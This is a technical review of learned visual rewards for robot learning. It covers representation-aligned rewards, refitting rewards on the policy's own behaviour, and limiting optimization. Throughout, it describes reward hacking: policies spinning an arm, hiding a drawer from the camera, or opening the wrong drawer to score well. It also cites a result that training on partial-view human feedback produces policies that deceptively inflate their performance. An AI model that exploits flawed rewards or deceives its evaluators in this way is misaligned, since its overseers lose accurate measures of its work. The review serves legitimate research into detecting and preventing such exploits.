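Representation alignment is meant to prevent the mistakes that testing a learned reward can reveal. It uses a person's rankings of videos to train the encoder to pick out the differences that matter for the task, and the reward then depends on those differences. In simulation, this has led to much better policies. But no published experiment appears to compare exploitation before and after alignment, and several known exploits don't depend on the features that alignment is supposed to remove.

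### How RAPL turns rankings into a reward

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, or RAPL. RAPL replaces the last layer of the image-recognition network ResNet-18 with one that reduces each image to 32 numbers, then trains only this new layer, using rankings of three videos at a time.

Suppose a person ranks the videos $o^i$, $o^j$ and $o^k$ from best to worst. RAPL takes this to mean that the second-best video should lie closer to the best one than the worst video does. If $d$ is the distance between two embedded videos, the probability of the ranking is

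$$P(o^i \succ o^j \succ o^k) = \frac{e^{-d(\phi(o^i),\,\phi(o^j))}}{e^{-d(\phi(o^i),\,\phi(o^j))} + e^{-d(\phi(o^i),\,\phi(o^k))}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with distances in place of scores. If the distances to the best video are 1 and 2.5, the model gives the ranking a probability of 82%. Training adjusts the layer to make the observed rankings more probable.

RAPL computes a reward by matching the frames of the robot's video to those of a preferred video so that the total distance between matched embeddings is as small as possible. Each robot frame's reward is the negative of its share of that total.

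This design offers some protection because the reward can't exceed zero, which it reaches only when the robot's video perfectly matches a preferred one. A network that predicts a score directly has no such limit, so a strange image can outscore every real success. With RAPL, a failure has to resemble a preferred video to score well. But the robot's own successes seldom match that video exactly, so a failure that matches it better can still score higher.

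### Results in simulation and on a physical arm

In one simulated task, a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal region together, not one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL produced a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to training on the true reward. Policies trained on the other learned rewards succeeded roughly 10% of the time or less. In a cluttered version, where the robot had to push rectangular blocks and leave the cubes alone, the RAPL policy succeeded about 65% of the time.

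The team also measured how closely each reward followed the true reward over the course of a video, using Spearman's rank correlation averaged over 100 videos:

| Reward | Grouping | Clutter |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Score predicted directly from preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| RAPL's matching with an untuned ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The last row is the closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it uses the same basic network and matching without the preference tuning. Alignment clearly made the reward more informative. It also needed few rankings. With only 25 triplets, the robot still succeeded about 45% of the time on the grouping task.

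Alignment also corrected some false positives. In a simpler simulation, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. An encoder trained to track progress gave high rewards to a video in which the robot got closer to the goal by crossing the zone, while RAPL gave that video a low reward.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to a physical arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. The starting policies often handled objects in ways the user disliked, such as squeezing a bag of chips in the middle. For each of three tasks, the team trained RAPL on 20 rankings from the user and used its reward to generate 200 synthetic ones. Direct preference optimization then made the preferred actions more likely, without needing further reward scores during training.

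The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted. Both learned rewards used the same 20 human rankings, and the results in the last column used 100 rankings made by hand.

| Task | Starting policy | RAPL | Direct preference reward | Rankings by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up a cup | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 20% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
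| Pick up a bag of chips | 40% | 70% | 40% | 60% |

A difference of 10 percentage points amounts to only one or two trials, which is not enough to establish that RAPL beat the hand-made rankings on any task in the table. The improvement over the starting policy is much larger, especially for the cup.

### What neither study measured

Neither RAPL paper compares the learned reward with the true reward as optimization continues. The simulation results show true success during training and learned rewards for recorded videos. The policies trained with the untuned encoder might have exploited its reward or failed for lack of guidance. That reward's near-zero correlation with the true reward is compatible with either explanation.

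RAPL's success rate shows that exploitation did not ruin the policy within the training period, but not whether longer training or a stronger optimizer would have led the policy to exploit a mistake in the reward. The correlations don't resolve this either, because the team computed them within each video. If the reward scored every frame of a failed attempt 0.5 too high, the correlation for that video would not change.

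The simulated rankings were also unusually good. A program ranked the videos by their true reward, calculated from the simulator's state, so a misleading camera view could not affect the rankings. The team also chose videos whose true rewards were spread about evenly from low to high. A designer who needs a learned reward because they lack the true one can't easily choose videos this way.

The encoder stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, so the policy could have kept exploiting any mistake in it. This makes the simulated experiments a more useful test than the trials on a physical arm. In those trials, the policy learned from a fixed set of synthetic rankings of its earlier behavior and never tried new actions in search of high RAPL scores.

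### The argument that alignment removes exploits

The argument for alignment as protection against exploitation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots exploit visual rewards through features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the pose of the arm.
2. Tuning the encoder on human rankings removes those features from the embedding.
3. Therefore, no exploits remain.

An experiment by Tien and colleagues with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, fits this argument. The arm had to reach a target, but the reward learned from preferences also increased slightly with joint speed, which happened to correlate with the true reward in the training data. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. Its average learned return was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward, but its true return was −42.7, compared with −5.6.

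The robot performed much better when the researchers removed the irrelevant measurements from the reward's input, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. The rewards in this study used simulator measurements, so the researchers could delete an irrelevant feature completely. An encoder's features are harder to separate, and tuning may only reduce the influence of the irrelevant ones.

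A small remaining influence on the reward can still matter. Suppose a reward equals minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the joint speed. If speeds in the training data never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.1 and hardly affects the rankings. But a robot that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2, more than it could by closing a distance of 1. If tuning cut the weight on speed by 90%, the robot would have to spin ten times as fast for the same gain. RAPL's upper limit on the reward protects against this particular kind of unbounded score.

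Preference training can introduce an irrelevant feature. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes experiments that trained an image generator on a visual reward for preference alignment. At first, the reward rose with PickScore, a separate measure of image quality. With longer training, PickScore stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for, because the reward model tended to score images with people higher. It also drifted toward an anime style. Image generators can change a picture much more freely than robots can, so this is only indirect evidence about robots.

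### Exploits through features that matter

A policy can also exploit features that are relevant to the task. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, removing the irrelevant measurements did not appear to help. The robot that carried the spoon past the mouth was exploiting the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward has to use.

In their itch-scratching task, the researchers removed the irrelevant measurements, supplied all the relevant ones and used error-free preferences, but the policy still failed. To succeed, the robot must touch the right place with the tool, move it far enough between contacts and avoid pressing too hard. Performance improved sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The reward model had not learned to combine the relevant features correctly, and removing irrelevant ones doesn't fix that.

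Wrong-object failures raise a similar difficulty. A reward for opening the middle drawer has to respond to a drawer sliding out, but the top drawer slides out in the same way. If the embedding records how far a drawer has opened but not which drawer it is, the reward fails because the embedding leaves out a necessary distinction rather than because it includes an irrelevant feature.

When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the images to put the unnamed objects back before scoring, wrong-object failures stopped increasing. This supports the idea that removing a known exploit from the reward's input can protect the policy. But the instruction determined which objects to put back. RAPL's encoder receives only images, so an encoder that had learned to ignore the top drawer would be useless for an instruction to open it.

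Human rankings can still teach an encoder to distinguish objects. RAPL's cluttered task required the robot to push blocks but not cubes, and the simulated rankings reflected this preference. The high success rate suggests that the encoder learned the distinction well enough to guide the policy. However, the paper does not report how often the robot pushed the wrong objects, and blocks are easier to tell from cubes than one drawer is from another.

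The loss of depth comes from the camera view. Overlap between the gripper and target in the image is a relevant feature because it normally means the gripper is getting closer to the target. Rankings that include failures where the gripper lines up with the target from the camera's view but is not near it could teach an encoder to use other depth cues. If the image contains no such cues, tuning the encoder cannot recover the distance.

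### Images outside the ranked videos

Human rankings constrain the encoder only on the videos people have seen, and optimization can lead the robot into situations those videos don't cover. Some evidence suggests that aligned encoders generalize. RAPL tuned an encoder on videos of a Franka arm and used it to train a Kuka arm, which looks different. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.59 to 0.47, and the Kuka arm succeeded about as often as when it was trained on the true reward.

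A different arm doing the same task is still a fairly mild change, because nobody chose the new images for their high scores. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) tested a harder case in *LipSim*, using DreamSim, an image-similarity measure whose encoders were also trained on human judgments of which of two images was more like a third. They searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its embedding. The original and its altered copy looked identical to a person, but DreamSim placed them as far apart as images of visibly different things.

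These results show that an encoder can agree with people on ordinary images and still give unreliable distances for slightly altered versions of them. They don't show that a robot would fool DreamSim, because a robot can't adjust individual pixels and would need the opposite error to exploit the reward, with the encoder rating a failure as too similar to success.

The researchers' solution was an encoder whose distances can't change faster than the image does. If $\delta$ is the change in the image, their method guarantees

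$$|d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_1 + \delta, x_2)| \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2 .$$

This guarantee is useful against tiny changes to the image but not against a moving arm. Suppose a gripper covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel color image and changes every value there by half its possible range. The upper bound on the distance is then about 43, but the distance can't exceed 2 anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

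A result by Bakshi and Bose helps explain both the benefit of alignment and its limits. They consider a reward that is a weighted sum of $k$ features, learned from comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. To guarantee a planner some gain with probability $1 - \delta$, the number of labelled pairs they require grows roughly in proportion to

$$C_q \left( k + \log \frac{1}{\delta} \right),$$

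where $C_q$ measures how much further the planner's options vary than the labelled examples did. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer. Reducing these to 32 would cut the requirement by a factor of about 15 at 95% confidence, if $C_q$ and the other terms stayed the same.

But if the planner can vary its behavior much more than the labelled examples did, $C_q$ can cancel that advantage. The result also assumes that the remaining features can express the true reward. RAPL's reward isn't a weighted sum, so these numbers are only a guide to why fewer features can help and why coverage still matters.

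### Relevant differences the encoder discards

Alignment has to remove irrelevant features and keep all the relevant ones. RAPL's final layer can't restore a difference that earlier layers have lost. If ResNet-18 produces the same features for a closed drawer and one open by a few millimeters, any final layer will give them the same embedding. When the layer reduces 512 features to 32, it ignores at least 480 independent directions of change, and some of these may matter for behavior that no ranked video showed.

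Tien and colleagues showed that leaving a feature out of the learned reward can make a policy fail. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the learned reward could use measurements of the food, but only 4% of the time when it could not. In the failures, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without food measurements in its input, so the failures came from the learned reward's lack of those measurements rather than the policy's.

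*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also suggests that irrelevant features aren't always the main problem, though it works with features written as code and not with images. It distinguishes missing features, irrelevant features, and features that are too broad or too narrow, such as a rule about laptops when the user means all electronics.

In simple navigation tasks, an earlier method that could only add features scored 0.95 (0 is the worst behavior and 1 is the best) when the needed correction was to remove an irrelevant feature, but only 0.59 when a feature needed to be broader. The robot also learned from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature, which probably helped it ignore irrelevant ones. A method that only filtered out irrelevant features would not have fixed the larger problem of features that were too narrow.

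Even with a perfect encoder, RAPL can lose information about the order of frames, because it embeds each frame separately and does not require matched frames to be in the same order. Suppose a preferred video shows the drawer closed for the first half and open for the second. The robot could keep the drawer closed for the first quarter of its video, open for the next half and closed again for the last quarter. If the arm poses also match, every frame has an exact counterpart, so the robot would receive the maximum reward even though the drawer is closed at the end.

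### Rankings from people who can't see the failure

Aligning an encoder with a person's perception can also reproduce that person's mistakes. If the evaluators who mistook the gripper's failure for a grasp in OpenAI's 2017 experiment had ranked videos for RAPL, they would have taught the encoder to represent that failure as similar to a real grasp.

If people notice that they can't tell two outcomes apart, the problem is milder but remains. Suppose videos $o^j$ and $o^k$ differ only in what happens behind the arm, and people choose between them at random. A maximum-likelihood fit makes their distances to the best video equal, because this gives each ranking a probability of 50%. The encoder then learns to ignore the hidden difference, although the robot may have succeeded in one video and failed in the other.

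In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. They prove that, under certain conditions, such training always produces policies that deceptively inflate their performance, try too hard to make a good impression, or both. Modeling what people could not see sometimes allows their feedback to determine the intended return up to a constant, but in other realistic cases several rewards remain possible.

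In RAPL's tests on a physical arm, a person both ranked the videos and graded the final behavior. If that person had consistently misjudged something, the grades would probably have contained the same mistake. RAPL's simulations avoided this problem because the true reward supplied the rankings.

### Searching hard against an image reward

The closest direct evidence comes from a reward model that Bakshi and Bose trained on camera images of the drawer task. The model, a small convolutional network, was trained on 500 clip comparisons and agreed with 87% of held-out labels.

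This was about the highest accuracy the test could measure. The program that produced the labels was designed to make some mistakes, and its labels matched the true order on only 86–88% of pairs, so even a perfect reward would have matched only about that share of the labels.

With a hard search, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs, and the true return was 283, versus 791 with a gentle search. Only the strength of the search differed, and a hard search worked well with the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failure.

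This experiment shows that learning visual features from preferences is not enough to prevent exploitation. The network learned to predict a score directly, so the experiment doesn't test RAPL, whose separate encoder and comparison with preferred videos might have made the high-scoring failures harder to reach. The labels contained errors, and the experiment covered only one task with ten runs. Still, an advocate of alignment would need to explain which part of RAPL prevents an intensive search from finding similar mistakes.

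### How to test alignment directly

A direct test would use the same matching formula to compute rewards from two copies of an encoder, one tuned on human rankings and the other left unchanged. Researchers would train the same starting policy on each reward, well beyond the point where success stops rising, and record the learned and true returns throughout. The starting policy should already succeed sometimes, so that the policy trained on the untuned reward doesn't fail only because it never finds a useful signal.

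Two further rewards would make the results easier to interpret. One would use an encoder tuned on randomly shuffled rankings, to separate the effect of human preferences from the effect of tuning. The other would be the true reward, to measure failures caused by the optimizer itself. With five runs for each of the four rewards and 5,040 rollouts per run, as in *CriticHack*, the test would take about 100,000 simulated rollouts.

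Tuning changes the scale of the rewards, so the researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy rather than at equal learned reward. They should also count each type of failure separately, including opening the wrong drawer, stopping short along the camera's line of sight and hiding the drawer behind the arm. Some of the human rankings should come from a single camera, since rankings based on the simulator's state would leave out cases where raters are deceived.

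After training, the researchers could score each policy's failures with both encoders. If the aligned encoder gave low scores to the failures that the untuned one had rewarded, alignment would have removed those exploits. If the policy trained on the aligned reward had also found other failures that scored highly, alignment would have replaced one set of exploits with another. A first version could avoid policy training by using Bakshi and Bose's planner and comparing the two encoders as the search becomes harder.

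## Refitting the reward on the policy's own behavior

Refitting uses the policy to find the reward's mistakes. Researchers train the policy for a while, collect the behavior that now scores well, label it, retrain the reward on the enlarged dataset and resume training the policy. If the robot has learned to hide a closed drawer behind its arm, those images are labeled as failures and the retrained reward stops scoring them highly. This corrects a mistake only after the policy has exploited it, and only if the resulting behavior is labeled as a failure.

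### Treating the robot's own images as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, automated the loop with a method called VICE. The only labels it needs are examples of success. On the drawer task, it would work as follows:

1. A person supplies images of the cabinet with its middle drawer open.
2. The robot practices with its current policy and stores its camera images.
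3. A classifier learns to tell the person's images from the robot's, with every practice image counting as a failure.
4. The policy trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output, and the process repeats from step 2.

The third step mislabels the robot's real successes, but the classifier can still rank them above its failures. Let $p_{\text{goal}}(s)$ be how often an image $s$ occurs among the person's examples, and $p_{\text{policy}}(s)$ how often it occurs in practice. With equal numbers of both, a classifier that outputs $D$ for this image has an average loss proportional to

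$$-p_{\text{goal}}(s) \log D - p_{\text{policy}}(s) \log (1 - D).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{goal}}/D = p_{\text{policy}}/(1-D)$, so the best output is

$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(s)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)} .$$

A hidden drawer never appears in the person's examples, so its optimal score is 0 as soon as the robot has produced the image. A real network can't separate all images perfectly, so its score falls gradually as the robot exploits the mistake more often. If the network can't distinguish 1% of the person's examples from a hidden drawer, the score is 0.50 when hidden drawers make up 1% of practice images, 0.09 at 10%, and 0.02 at 60%.

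Real successes lose score too, but much less. If all the person's examples show an open middle drawer, images of an open middle drawer score 0.95 when they make up 5% of the robot's practice images, 0.67 at 50% and 0.50 at 100%. At 100%, the robot's images match the person's, so even the best classifier can't tell them apart better than chance.

Fu and colleagues build the policy's known action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ into the classifier, so the network has to learn only $p_\theta$:

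$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)} .$$

Their reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first term favors situations that resemble success. The second favors actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps its behavior varied.

Simulation experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to separate successes from the situations a random policy reaches. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better. The last column shows results with a reward of 1 whenever the goal was actually reached.

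| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In a variant that required the walking robot to reach the goal only once, the fixed classifier left it 3.93 meters away on average, farther than the 3 meters at which it started. This suggests the classifier misdirected the robot, but the runs varied widely. VICE also beat the true success signal on two of the three tasks, so part of its advantage came from a smoother reward. The distances don't show how much came from removing exploits.

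VICE can also penalize correct outcomes. If a shelf has two free slots and every example shows a book in the left-hand one, a book in the right-hand slot has $p_{\text{goal}} = 0$ and counts as a failure. If the network can't distinguish the middle drawer from the top one, refitting lowers the score of both.

An old exploit can also return. If the negatives come only from recent practice, images of an abandoned exploit drop out of the training data, and its score may rise again. Singh and colleagues addressed this in their 2019 version by drawing negatives from all stored experience. If an exploit filled 60% of the images in one of ten equal rounds, it would still make up 6% of all the stored images.

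### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

In the 2018 experiments, the pushing task alone took 10,000 examples of success. Singh and colleagues started with 80 per task on a physical arm and asked a person about a few more images during practice. They first tried the usual approach of asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, but it worked poorly. Asking about the image with the highest predicted probability of success worked better, because only images with high scores can be false positives.

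The table gives the number of images they asked about and the success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Images | Practice | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

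The person labelled less than half a percent of the images collected during practice. In five simulated runs per method, the combined method nearly always learned to open a cabinet door, while queries alone and VICE alone each failed in some runs.

Without VICE, a "no" answer to a query adds a failure to the training data. VICE already counts the queried image as a failure, so only a "yes" changes the data, by adding a success. The improvement over VICE alone must therefore have come from the extra successes, including some that VICE would otherwise have penalized. Labeling a few dozen false positives as failures was enough for the cloth task but not for the book task.

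### Comparisons, sketches and confirmations

Christiano and colleagues tested refitting in 2017, using comparisons between clips. They trained one reward network on comparisons collected throughout the policy's training and another only on comparisons from the start. The second network captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximized it sometimes behaved strangely, such as by playing endless volleys in Pong. But comparisons take more of people's time. Singh and colleagues estimated that even simulated tasks without images need about a thousand comparisons.

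Cabi and colleagues introduced *reward sketching* in 2019, and McKinney and colleagues list it as an alternative to comparisons. A person watches a video of an attempt and draws a curve of how well it is going over time. If the drawer slides out and then back, the curve rises and falls, so the label also records when the attempt went wrong. One curve over 100 frames orders up to 4,950 pairs of frames, though many of these orderings are largely redundant.

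A supervisor can also confirm successes as they happen. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses these confirmations to retrain a success classifier while a physical robot practices. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the person confirms a success, or when the classifier's output exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row. Only the person's confirmations become positive labels in retraining. Every other image is labeled a failure, even if the classifier accepted it, so retraining doesn't reinforce the classifier's false positives.

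This again mislabels some successes, because people confirm late or forget. If $Y = 1$ means that image $o$ shows a success and $C = 1$ means that the person confirmed it, then

$$P(C = 1 \mid o) = q(o)\, P(Y = 1 \mid o),$$

where $q(o)$ is the chance that the person confirms a success that looks like this. If $q$ is the same for all images, the classifier still ranks them correctly. Suppose, though, that the person confirms 90% of successes in clear view but only 30% of those behind the arm. A hidden drawer that is open with probability 0.9 then gets a target of 0.27, while a visible one that is open with probability 0.5 gets 0.45.

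*Positive-unlabeled learning* avoids treating every unconfirmed image as a failure. It treats practice images as a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ are successes. Let $\ell$ be the loss an image would incur if its label were "failure". If the robot's successes look like the person's examples, the loss on real failures follows by subtraction:

$$(1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}[\ell] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{goal}}[\ell] .$$

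The correction stops the scores of real successes from drifting toward one half as the policy improves. However, it requires an estimate of $\alpha$, which changes throughout training.

EvoHIL tested its retrained classifier by changing the scene twice while a robot practiced pushing candy. The retrained classifier's agreement with the person's confirmations fell after each change, then recovered, and ended at about 96%, while the original classifier's agreement stayed low. This single run tested whether retraining could cope with a new scene. It did not test whether retraining stopped the robot from exploiting the reward.

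### Labelling a planner's own trajectories

Bakshi and Bose tested refitting under a strong search. They first trained a reward for a drawer task on 500 comparisons of recorded behavior, and hard search against it lowered the true return. In a second version, they trained the initial reward on only 250 comparisons of recorded behavior and let the planner search against it. They then took the other 250 comparisons from the resulting episodes and retrained the reward.

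The table gives the true return under hard search, with successful runs in parentheses. The cautious ensemble scores a plan by the average of five reward networks minus one standard deviation, which lowers the score of plans on which the networks disagree.

| Source of the 500 comparisons | One reward network | Cautious ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|
| All from recorded behavior | 504 (11/20) | 801 (10/10) |
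| Half from the planner's episodes | 834 (8/10) | 975 (10/10) |

Moving half the labels, without adding any, raised the return by 330 points. Together with the ensemble, this brought the return above the cloned policy's 898, so the search now improved on its starting point. A single network trained on 2,000 comparisons of recorded behavior had reached about the same return, 948.

The experiment covers one task, and its reward used simulator state and program-generated labels. Human labels might help less, because people struggle to order close pairs, and a planner's episodes may produce many close pairs if they resemble each other.

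### Collecting or creating failures before training

Many robot builders look for the reward's mistakes before the policy starts learning. In the 2024 system by Luo and colleagues, a person steers the robot to collect images for the reward classifier, tests the classifier, and collects more images of whatever it gets wrong. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot practices. *PAKT* (2026) uses a similar procedure with about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure per task. The failure images are chosen to include near misses, such as a memory card that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot.

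These near misses are a person's guesses about what the policy will do. *CLIFT* (2026) comes closer to refitting because the 100 pairs that people compare include attempts by the first trained policy. It then keeps the resulting reward model for every later round of training, so the comparisons never cover what later policies learn to do.

Simulation can supply many more failures. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and disturbs the robot at a chosen stage. Shifting the planned grasp makes the gripper close on air, and rotating the hand during transport makes the object fall. The progress label rises until the failure and then declines. The dataset combines about 12,000 trajectories generated this way, including undisturbed ones, with others from existing datasets. Removing the failures from the training data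 raised the reward model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the scripted disturbances don't include acting on the wrong object or hiding the object from the camera. The policy experiments don't test exploitation either, because Fang and colleagues kept the true completion signal in the reward. In simulation, the learned part of the reward could add at most 1 over a whole attempt, the same amount the policy received for completing the task.

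*FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion from a recorded robot failure into another recording and uses a video-generating network to show the result. In a preliminary comparison, adding these videos to real data raised a failure detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.51 and the number of failures it found from 28 to 33 out of 36. If the recorded failures came from the current policy, one exploit could provide training examples in many scenes. However, the comparison didn't include training a policy on the detector's output.

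Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, try to do without failures altogether. From recent images and the instruction, their network predicts how the image's embedding would change over the next half second of a successful attempt. The reward compares this prediction with the actual change. If $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the two changes and $m$ is the shorter one's length divided by the longer one's, the reward is

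$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m),$$

limited to between −1 and 1. A movement in the right direction but half as long as predicted earns 0.35. A robot that stays still earns about −0.3 per step when the network expects movement, so it can't collect reward by parking in a pose that looks nearly finished.

In simulation, with five runs per task, robot policies learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly with Dream2Reward but learned neither task with Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates progress. On the microwave task, the average learned reward late in training, rescaled to between 0 and 1, differed from the true success rate by 0.001 with Dream2Reward and by 0.222 with Robo-Dopamine. Among the 20% of policy checkpoints that Robo-Dopamine scored highest, the true success rate was only 0.5%.

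The reward network stayed frozen throughout, so refitting isn't always necessary. But the experiments covered only two simple tasks and one competing method, and the formula could allow other exploits. With VIP's reward, undoing a movement subtracts exactly the reward that the movement added. With this formula, four forward steps of the predicted length add 4, while one backward jump of four times that length subtracts only about 0.48. A robot that could repeat this cycle would gain reward without finishing the task. There is no sign in the experiments that a policy learned to do this.

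### Labelling cost and a moving target

The number of labels needed for refitting depends on which rollouts people label. A *CriticHack* training run has 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, so labelling five per round would take 200 labels. If the robot opens the wrong drawer in 10% of rollouts, people who label five at random will miss this mistake in 59% of rounds. They would find it much sooner by labelling the five highest-scoring rollouts if the reward ranks those failures near the top.

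Each refit also changes the reward the policy learns from. In off-policy learning, the robot's value estimates depend on stored experience, which may include rewards from before the correction. If the step that hid the drawer keeps its old reward of 1, its estimated value can stay high. Singh and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the reward with the current network whenever they reuse a stored step. EvoHIL leaves old rewards unchanged to give the value estimates a stable history. It also limits sudden changes by updating the classifier only if the new version's balanced accuracy on held-out labels exceeds 0.92, and then moving the weights only a tenth of the way to their new values.

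The changing scale makes the learned reward a poor measure of progress. Under VICE, a success can score 0.95 early in training and 0.50 at the end, even though the robot has become much better at the task. Researchers therefore need separate trials, judged by a person or checked against the simulator's state, to know whether the policy is improving.

Refitting can also penalize good behavior, as push-back may have done in Ayalew and colleagues' reaching task. Labels from a person reduce this risk if the person can recognize success.

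### Exploits that the labels reward

Repeatedly refitting the reward can leave the exploits that are hardest to see, such as the misleading gripper position in OpenAI's 2017 grasping example. Suppose a policy could exploit ten mistakes in the reward, and the person who labels its behavior can recognize nine of them. Refitting can remove those nine one by one. When the policy exploits the tenth, the person labels the behavior a success, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake.

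*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about language models. It recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy, but warns that this can lead to a new and less visible form of reward hacking. A robot's designers can measure the outcome in another way, which is often not possible for text. A second camera or a sensor in the drawer could provide the labels during training, even if the final reward uses one camera. VICE has no person who could be fooled during practice, but it has the same weakness when a failure looks like a success in the images from its only camera.

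### Training a new policy on a refitted reward

Refitting can produce a good policy without producing a good reward. McKinney and colleagues showed this by freezing refitted rewards and using them to train new policies from random starting parameters. In their main experiment, the simulated robot HalfCheetah learned from 2,000 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. They varied the first policy's practice from 1 to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each practice length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

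Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. The team's hypothesis is that with 8 million steps, the first policy already ran well during most of the comparisons, so the reward learned mainly to distinguish good running from slightly better running. A new policy starts by moving badly, and few comparisons would have shown how bad movement turns into good movement. Consistent with this, the comparisons from one of the longest runs mostly covered behavior with high true rewards.

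A simpler experiment shows how high rewards can survive in places the first policy rarely visits. A simulated agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Once it had learned to do so, few comparisons covered the other room, and single reward networks gave some positions there very high scores. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

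None of these rewards used images, and in another small grid world longer practice didn't cause this harm. The finding matters to a builder who wants to reuse the reward for a different arm, a larger policy or a stronger optimizer, but not to someone who keeps the first policy and discards the reward. For reuse, the comparisons should probably include early, clumsy behavior as well as the latest high-scoring attempts.

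*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, where new policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal. In the glucose simulation, however, performance fell when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

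## Limiting how far the policy is optimized

The main alternative to correcting the reward's mistakes by refitting it is to limit how far the policy is optimized, so that the policy doesn't exploit them. Each method relies on an assumption about where the mistakes are, for example that they lie far from the starting policy's behavior or where several reward networks disagree. No method worked best in every experiment. These methods protect least against failures that the starting policy already makes and that the reward model scores too high with high confidence.

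### Stopping early or penalizing distance

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy close to the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward is accurate near it and less accurate further away.

A policy that stays very close to its starting policy can't do much worse than it, whatever the reward's mistakes are. If the KL divergence between the two over a whole rollout is $K$, then by Pinsker's inequality the share of rollouts with any given outcome can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, $K$ must be no more than 0.02. Useful training moves the policy much further than that. In the *CriticHack* runs that trained the second starting policy on Robometer, the divergence after 10 of the 40 rounds averaged 0.46 per decision, or about 35 over a rollout's 75 decisions, and success had risen by only 1.1 points.

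Evaluations during these runs show the effect stopping early would have had. The table gives changes in percentage points. It includes a combined reward, which is Robometer's score multiplied by the output of the success classifier trained on simulator labels.

| Rounds | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong object | Combined reward: success | Combined reward: wrong object |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
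| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping after 20 rounds would have nearly halved the increase in wrong-object failures, but it would also have reduced the gain in success by almost two thirds. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth of these failures. Under the exponential tilt, a stronger penalty reduces the increase without reversing it, because these failures still score above average. The combined reward reached the same gain in success by round 20 with no increase in wrong-object failures, so correcting the reward worked much better than stopping early.

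Early stopping is more useful when the true return rises and then falls, as it did for the planner on HalfCheetah. But the designer has to measure the true return separately to find the peak, and measuring only success would not have revealed the problem in the drawer runs.

### Rare failures with extreme scores

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward gives enormous scores to very rare behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for *heavy-tailed* reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

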